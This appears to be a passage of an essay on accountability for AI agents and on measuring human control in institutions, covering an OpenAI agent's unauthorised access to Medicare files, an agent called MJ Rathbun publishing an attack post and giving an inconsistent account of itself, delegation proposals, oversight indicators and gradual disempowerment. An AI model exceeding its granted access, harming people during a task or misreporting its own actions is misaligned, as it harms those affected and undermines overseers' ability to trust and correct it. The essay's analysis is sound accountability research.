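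Kwon opened his evidence by apologising, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately, even before it had all the facts. The company now monitors models in training in real time, and it had alerted New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. The federal government was still considering whether the Medicare access had broken Australian law, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

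OpenAI could reconstruct the incident because it had built the model, run the agent and kept the records. Even so, Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search those records, about 50 petabytes of data, for other incidents, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The agency would have needed only one alert on the day of the access.

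### Would the proposed remedies have helped?

An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents wherever it acts, like a number plate. Shambaugh needed to reach someone who could stop the agent. He already knew it was an agent, so a label reading only "AI" would not have helped him. If GitHub had required a registered operator for every agent account, it could have forwarded his complaint the same day without revealing the operator's name.

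Shambaugh calls for labels that identify AI, traceable ownership, liability for operators, and duties on platforms to enforce these rules. The platforms' duties are probably the most important part, because anyone who runs OpenClaw at home could leave the label off. A platform would then have to check whether its ordinary users are people, and honest users would lose some privacy.

With an identifier, the agency could later have searched its logs for every visit by OpenAI's agents instead of relying on the company to say what they had done. The identifier would not have prevented the Medicare access, and it would have alerted nobody if the agency had no system that checked for identifiers.

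Under authenticated delegation, a proposal by South and colleagues (2025), Ms Brandt would give the office's agent a digitally signed statement of who authorised it, what it may do and until when. Each further agent would have to pass this statement on, and the payroll system would check it before acting. Because the statement would show that Ms Brandt had authorised only reading, the system would refuse to withdraw anything.

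A signed statement of the agent's permissions would have made less difference in the two real cases. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to blog often and to deal with comments itself, so the statement might well have allowed the attack. In the Medicare case the agent accessed the non-public files without permission, and a permission check protects a system only if agents can't get in without passing it.

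The same difficulty applies to the rule that a delegate must never hold more authority than its principal. If A₀ is the set of things the principal may do, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the sets for successive agents, the rule is

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

so each agent can pass on only permissions it already has. If Ms Brandt gives the first agent permission only to read, no later agent can obtain permission to withdraw a report, whatever login the office owns. But MJ Rathbun's operator was free to write a nasty blog post, so the agent did not exceed its principal's authority by publishing one. OpenAI had no right to the Medicare files, so its agent had none either. The agent broke the rule, and nothing outside the agent enforced it.

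The rule also permits harmful combinations of actions. Ms Brandt may read claimants' incomes and may write to the council. An agent with both permissions could send the council every claimant's income without exceeding her authority. Permissions therefore need a purpose attached, but a purpose is much harder for a computer to check than a login.

Chan and colleagues (2025) use the term "agent infrastructure" for shared systems outside the agents themselves that help to attribute their actions, shape how they interact, and detect and repair harm. One example would be a common channel for reporting incidents, which would have changed the Medicare case the most. If OpenAI had notified the government within 48 hours of the date by which it had recorded the incident, the email would have arrived by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. If an alarm in June had started the same 48-hour limit,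 the email would have arrived on 21 June, 81 days earlier than it did. A direct line to the right officials might also have saved some of the nine days after the email arrived.

Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in accountability. In their fictional example, robots from several countries help after an earthquake, and one delivers supplies hours late. The human operator asks it why. The robot had made way for a rescue robot and then met an obstacle not on its map. It had not requested a new map because its rules allowed this only when the old one was at least a day out of date. The operator shortens the limit to an hour and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later several drones break down, and the operator has to explain that decision to a supervisor.

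The example is useful because the first correction causes the next failure, and a person has to answer for it. To give such answers, an agent has to record the situation at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons and the results. Cranefield and Oren accept that nobody yet knows how much of this information is enough, and they present the idea as a research agenda, not a working system.

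Their robots also answer truthfully. MJ Rathbun gave an account of its own conduct in a GitHub comment. It claimed that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh did not much trust the comment. An investigator would need records from the time of the attack, and only the anonymous operator was likely to have them.

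### A new gap or a longer chain?

Agents mostly extend an existing problem. Ms Brandt's question went wrong because each company's system passed on too little information, which also happens between the suppliers of an ordinary program. In both real cases, someone had started the agent, given it tools and kept the power to stop it.

The strongest argument for a new kind of accountability gap is that an agent's steps do not exist until it takes them. A tribunal can read a rule specification years later and find the double counting, but it can review an agent's steps only if something recorded them at the time. This makes good logging far more urgent, but the people who decided to run the agent without it are still answerable.

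The position of the injured person has changed more. A right to an explanation only helps people who know whom to ask. Ms Adler knows which office refused her, and the people who received a Robodebt letter knew which department had sent it, so they had somewhere to send their appeals, though these often failed. Shambaugh had no relationship with the agent's operator and no way to start one, and Services Australia did not know that it had anything to complain about.

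One person with a home computer can now also cause harm that used to take much more effort. They have no press office, no regulator and no files that a court could order them to hand over. OpenAI, a large company with a reputation to protect, answered questions in parliament 26 days after its email, but MJ Rathbun's operator answered anonymously and chose which questions to answer.

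## How can human agency be defined and measured in an institution?

MJ Rathbun's operator could switch the agent off at any time. Ms Adler's benefits office has managers, contracts and manuals, but it is less clear that anyone there could stop the software or would know when to. Such offices tend to respond that humans still decide. Outsiders can test that claim only if it refers to things they can look up or count. The concept of institutional agency is meant to make this possible. It is defined as the capacity of people in an organisation to set, understand, refuse and reverse its decisions.

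### Free will is a separate question

Philosophers who discuss agency usually ask whether a being can act freely and deserve praise or blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) summarise the main positions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Libertarians believe people have a special power to escape the causes that act on them. Sceptics believe nobody has this power and nobody is ever morally responsible. Compatibilists believe a person can be responsible for actions that have causes, as long as she has rational control over those actions.

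Whether people in a benefits office can refuse and reverse its decisions is a separate question from whether they have free will. A libertarian about free will and a sceptic could count the benefit refusals that officials overturned last week and get the same number. They would disagree only about whether the officials deserved any credit.

Software can be analysed as an agent without deciding what it is. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, Dowding and Taylor (2024) treat algorithms as agents that act for their users, much as a mechanic acts for a car's owner, but say that present systems are not moral agents. They use "opportunistic" only to mean that an algorithm's decisions differ from what the user wants.

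List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that organisations can be agents too. He defines an agent as something that has something like beliefs about how things are, something like goals, and the ability to act on both. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its pursuit of profit, and international relations theorists treat states in a similar way. List argues that if we can't make sense of what an organisation does without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it is one. A group of people who happen to be walking down the same street doesn't meet this test.

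A benefits office probably counts as an agent, because it keeps records, tries to pay eligible claimants and catch fraud, and acts accordingly. But the office's agency is not the same as that of the people in it. With new software deciding claims, the office might pursue its goals faster and more consistently even though nobody who works there can explain or stop a refusal. An inspector therefore shouldn't accept good results as evidence that people are in charge.

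List proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are built to be moral agents, someone has taken on liability for them, or both. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, argues that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, and that transferring liability works only because we already have rules for holding groups responsible. A regulator could apply such rules to the benefits office without deciding whether a fraud model is a moral agent.

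### Authority on paper

*What Is an Institution?* (Searle, 2007) defines an institution as a collectively accepted system of rules that lets people create new facts. The rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of printed paper counts as money in the euro area, and an official's click counts as a refusal under the housing benefit statute. Such rules can build on each other. Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language* gives the example of sounds that count as a sentence, which counts as a promise, which can count as a contract. In the same way, the council's computer counted the refusal of Ms Adler's housing benefit claim as a reason to deny her the heating discount.

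A status brings rights and duties. *Status functions and institutional facts* explains that these give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. If Ms Brandt has the authority to stop the software, the provider's engineers have a reason to obey her even if they would rather not.

Searle contrasts a status with the function of a pocket knife, which cuts because of its physical structure. Ms Brandt's authority is a status, which the head of benefits could create this afternoon by signing a letter. A caseworker's ability to calculate an income is more like the knife's function, because no letter can create it. An office can therefore gain the authority to stop its software much faster than it can develop a way of working without it, and an inspector needs different evidence for each.

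Even the letter isn't conclusive proof that Ms Brandt has the power it describes, because on Searle's account a status exists only as long as people accept it. If the engineers would call their own boss before obeying her, she doesn't fully have that power. The only way to find out is to have her give the order.

But acceptance doesn't settle who ought to have power. *Restructuring Searle’s Making the Social World* objects that a theory based on collective acceptance cannot explain why people have human rights even where nobody recognises those rights. Everyone in the office might be wrong to agree that claimants have no right to question a score.

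### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but nobody had explained in detail what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to do so.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory by Fischer and Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble outside may recognise a strong reason to help but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a person's mind to a whole arrangement of people and machines, and derive two necessary conditions.

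*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. The result must change if the relevant facts change, so being correct in one case isn't enough. One program accurately distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be present when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink before driving.

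In Ms Adler's case, the relevant reason is the income limit in the statute. If she had earned 2,000, the program would have correctly calculated an average above the limit. But the duplicate wage report also raised the average, although her income hadn't changed. The program was partly responding to the number of reports, just as the other program responded to snow. Tracking therefore fails for claimants with refiled wages, though it may hold for everyone else. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, how much reliability is enough depends on the context.

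They also point out that an organisation can improve tracking by changing the machine's surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control in a lane without cyclists. Likewise, the office could send every claim with a refiled report to a caseworker until the company corrects the program.

The tracing condition also fails. The analyst understood the calculation but considered it a technical detail for which no claimant would ever hold him responsible. The manager knew he might have to answer for refusals, but suppose he assumed the program counted months, not reports. Each would then have only half of what the condition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure with weapons, where programmers who know a system's limits leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the system.

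The standard "in a position to understand" could be too lenient on the office, since anybody with access to the specification arguably meets it. An inspector would test understanding better by asking the manager to explain, without preparation, how the program treats a corrected wage report.

Under this account, users also have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do their job properly. Before confirming the first claim, the official should have objected to reviewing sixty claims without wage reports. Designers must not make this check unreasonably difficult.

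But the definition doesn't say whose reasons the system must track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. By the same reasoning, Robodebt comes close to meeting the definition, because some of the officials responsible wanted savings, understood the averaging and could expect to be blamed for it. Whether it does meet the definition depends on whether the relevant reasons are theirs or those of the parliament that wrote the Social Security Act. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) identifies an ambiguity in the account and tries to resolve it so that designers can apply the account more easily. However the ambiguity is resolved, this kind of control protects people from a system that nobody is in charge of, but not from misuse by those in charge.

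### Five things to measure

The two conditions tell an inspector what to look for but give him little to count. Tran's five conditions and the 20 diagnostic questions from Nguyen and colleagues mostly ask whether an arrangement exists. Five indicators would show how well it works:

- whether a named owner can stop the system without asking anyone else
- how long it takes to halt the system
- how much work the fallback has handled in a test
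- how many decisions officials override, compared with the errors an audit finds
- what share of successful challenges changed the office's practice

Suppose a larger benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a week. Auditors recheck a random sample of the program's proposals before any official sees them, and find that 3 per cent are wrong. That is 300 a week. The officials override 0.4 per cent of the proposals, or 40. Even if every override corrects an error, review catches at most

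40 / 300 ≈ 13 per cent

of the errors. If only half the overrides are right, the officials correct 20 wrong decisions and spoil 20 correct ones. The office then ends the week with 300 wrong decisions, exactly as many as it would have had without any review.

The audit gives only an estimate. With a sample of 500, the true error rate probably lies between 1.5 and 4.5 per cent, so the most that review could catch is between 9 and 27 per cent of the errors. Even at 27 per cent, nearly three-quarters of the errors would remain. The inspector could not have judged the review from the 40 overrides alone, because 40 would be plenty in an office whose program made 40 errors a week.

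The office makes 2,000 decisions each working day. If the system takes two working days to halt after the owner gives the order, another 4,000 people receive decisions, and about 120 of those decisions are wrong. If it takes one hour of an eight-hour day, 250 more people receive decisions, and about 8 are wrong.

In a test, the fallback caseworkers decided 1,500 claims in a week, which is 15 per cent of the load. If the owner stops the program, she prevents 300 wrong decisions a week but makes 8,500 people wait. She will have good reason to be very reluctant to stop it, so her power to do so is worth little, even if her letter of appointment is perfectly clear.

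But she may not have to stop everything. If 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions are refusals, she could let the program keep approving claims and send all the refusals to the caseworkers, who can handle 1,500 decisions. The same 15 per cent capacity would then cover every decision that could lead to someone losing their home, though some wrong approvals would get through. An inspector should therefore ask which decisions the fallback can take over, as well as how many.

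Suppose, finally, that the office accepted 120 challenges last year and then removed the causes of 30 of them, or 25 per cent. If those 30 shared one cause and the other 90 had nine different ones, the office removed only one cause in ten. Both the share of challenges and the share of causes are worth publishing.

These figures are plausible but unproven signs of control. Testing them would require comparing many offices to see whether those with better figures correct their mistakes sooner.

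### How to cheat

An office that knows what an inspector will measure can improve the figure and leave everything else alone.

| Indicator | How to game it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Appoint someone junior who will take the blame but wouldn't dare stop anything | Ask when she last stopped the system, or have her do it |
| Time to halt | Hold a drill on a quiet Sunday and stop the clock when she presses the button | Choose the day without warning and wait until the last decision has stopped taking effect |
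| Fallback | Give the caseworkers easy claims, or borrow staff for the week | Draw the claims at random and audit the results |
| Overrides | Set officials a quota | Check whether each override was right |
| Challenges that changed practice | Reject difficult challenges, and count a new sentence in a leaflet as a change | Let an outsider decide which challenges were justified, then test whether the error recurs |

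The quota would do the most damage. Suppose the manager hears that 3 per cent of proposals are wrong and tells the officials to override 3 per cent. With no time to investigate, they choose 300 claims at random. About 9 of these will be real errors, and the officials will change the other 291 from right to wrong. The office now makes 582 wrong decisions a week instead of 300, even though overrides as a share of errors have risen from 13 to 100 per cent.

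### Losing influence gradually

An office could score well on measures of human agency every year and still be part of a larger change that none of its figures would show. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system planning to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why systems such as the economy and the state serve people: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't work without people. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator can't ignore all of them. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence more important than deliberate steering,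 and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions depend less on people. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from other states. Officials can refuse an order, but a government that automates their work no longer needs their consent. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to one that is funded by oil revenue and can therefore neglect its citizens.

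Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to correct another would shift the problem. If the state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, for example, those people would have an income, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies would meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but decide less and less. In the worst one, they can no longer secure food or energy.

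In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios are technologically deterministic. In them, technology develops by its own logic, and feedback increases the danger but never limits it. People in real societies notice what is happening, form movements, fight over new technology and sometimes reverse a trend. How they react depends on what they believe about AI as well as on what it does. Jedlička therefore expects serious social conflict, perhaps even before the most advanced systems arrive.

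This criticism of the emphasis is fair, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that people might not manage to notice and coordinate, because pressure in one area weakens them in the others. They also propose taxes, limits on what AI may decide and mandatory human oversight, though they expect most such limits to be stopgaps. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to resist, but that resistance could still fail.

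Robodebt gives some support to each side. Claimants, lawyers and journalists opposed the scheme until the government gave it up, which is the kind of feedback Jedlička misses. But this took years, even though the scheme was simple and had a known owner. The case also casts doubt on how much a state's dependence on its officials protects people. Colleen Taylor was one of those officials, and her managers heard her objections, but the averaging continued. In the Netherlands, officials enforced the all-or-nothing rule against parents for years. Such dependence may give more protection in matters of taxes and armies than inside a single agency.

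It is hardest to establish whether the process would be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how well democratic procedures still influence policy, but they report no values for these measures. They identify a mechanism that could operate but do not show how far it has progressed.

### A number between 0 and 1

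Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, express the same concern as a quantity. They write effective human agency at time *t* as

H(t) ∈ [0, 1],

where 0 means that people have no meaningful influence and 1 that they have strong influence. They stress that delegating decisions does not by itself amount to disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A claim that the loss is permanent needs separate evidence. They therefore distinguish H from the probability that people will keep or regain their influence. An office that has just automated everything might have a low H but good prospects, because its former caseworkers still live in the same town.

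Sienicki and Sienicki call H a conceptual shorthand, not a calibrated scale, and say it leaves open how influence is distributed and which decisions people can still contest. Calculating H would raise a further problem, because the result depends on how the scores are combined. If Tran's two hospitals each get a 1 for what they have and a 0 for what they lack, the hospital with authority but no alternative averages 0.5, and so does the one with an alternative but no authority. A third hospital that has half of each also averages 0.5. If we multiply the scores instead, because correcting a system requires both, the same three hospitals get 0, 0 and 0.25.

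The distribution used to weight people matters even more. Suppose a minister can change anything in a system and the 10,000 claimants can change nothing. H is 0.5 if the minister and the claimants count as two equal groups, but about 0.0001 if every person counts equally. A government could choose whichever figure it preferred. Reporting the indicators separately is less convenient, but it makes it harder to hide a missing fallback behind a good average.

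### Can the procedure survive without the judgment?

*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by the founder of a company that builds AI systems, describes a firm that ranks job applicants with software. The software learned from the firm's old records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter can override the ranking at any time, and the firm knows who signed each decision. But the recruiter never asked what "high performer" meant or whether it was the right thing to look for. Walton says she has control but hasn't authored the decision. In his view, somebody has to exercise judgment over the system's purpose, the standards for its results, how to check those results, whether to act on them, and the final form that someone must answer for.

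Walton adds that better software makes this problem worse, because a recruiter who has seen the system succeed a hundred times has a sensible reason to stop checking. He compares this with the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers and managers saw a component return intact from flights beyond its tested limits and took each safe return as a sign that the limits didn't matter.

This is a serious objection to the five indicators, because the firm could do well on all of them. It could name an owner, stop the software within a minute and have experienced recruiters ready to take over. Its auditors would find few errors if they also used the firm's definition of a high performer.

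Part of the answer is to audit the organisation against rules it didn't write. In a benefits office, that would be the statute as courts interpret it. An inspector can also ask who chose the organisation's own standard, which alternatives they rejected and when anyone last reconsidered it. A complete record of the refusal of Ms Adler's claim would have shown that the manager chose a threshold of 70 because it kept refusals below 10 per cent, and that nobody had made the judgment that mattered, about who is entitled to housing benefit.

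A record still can't prove that somebody thought about a question, especially now that a language model can write the reasons. A better test is to make someone defend the standard before a tribunal or committee that can ask follow-up questions, though a glib manager might pass it. Some of Walton's objection therefore stands, but it doesn't follow that an official must reconsider everything in every case. Parliament has decided who should get housing benefit, and an office that makes 10,000 decisions a week should not reopen that question in each one.

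### Which humans?

"Human control" may also mean control by a few humans over all the others. The answer is to break the definition down by person. In Ms Adler's office, after Ms Brandt's appointment, it would look like this:

| | Set the rule | Understand the result | Refuse it | Reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's analyst | Chose how to count income | The calculation, but not its effects | No | Can change the program if the company agrees |
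| Office manager | Chose the threshold | Only partly | Yes | Can raise the threshold |
| Official | No | No | On paper | No |
| Ms Brandt | Can order a change | Since June | Yes | Yes, if the law lets her reopen old claims |
| Ms Adler | No | Not from her letter | No | Can ask a tribunal within a month |

Every column contains someone who can at least partly do what it describes, so the office has some justification for saying that humans set, understand, refuse and reverse its decisions. But these people are in different rows, and the official who signs the result and the woman it affects know the least about it.

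Dowding and Taylor distinguish harm to the users of an algorithm, who have some say in choosing it, from harm to people who have none. They concentrate on users and recommend institutions that help users compare algorithms and decide whether to use one. That would help the benefits office choose a better supplier, but Ms Adler can't choose a different benefits office.

If the office gave a second manager the power to stop the system, it would do better on the first indicator, but her row would stay the same. An inspector should therefore also ask who started each change in the office's practice. If managers started all of them, humans control the system, but a claimant who finds a mistake in it still depends on a manager taking an interest.
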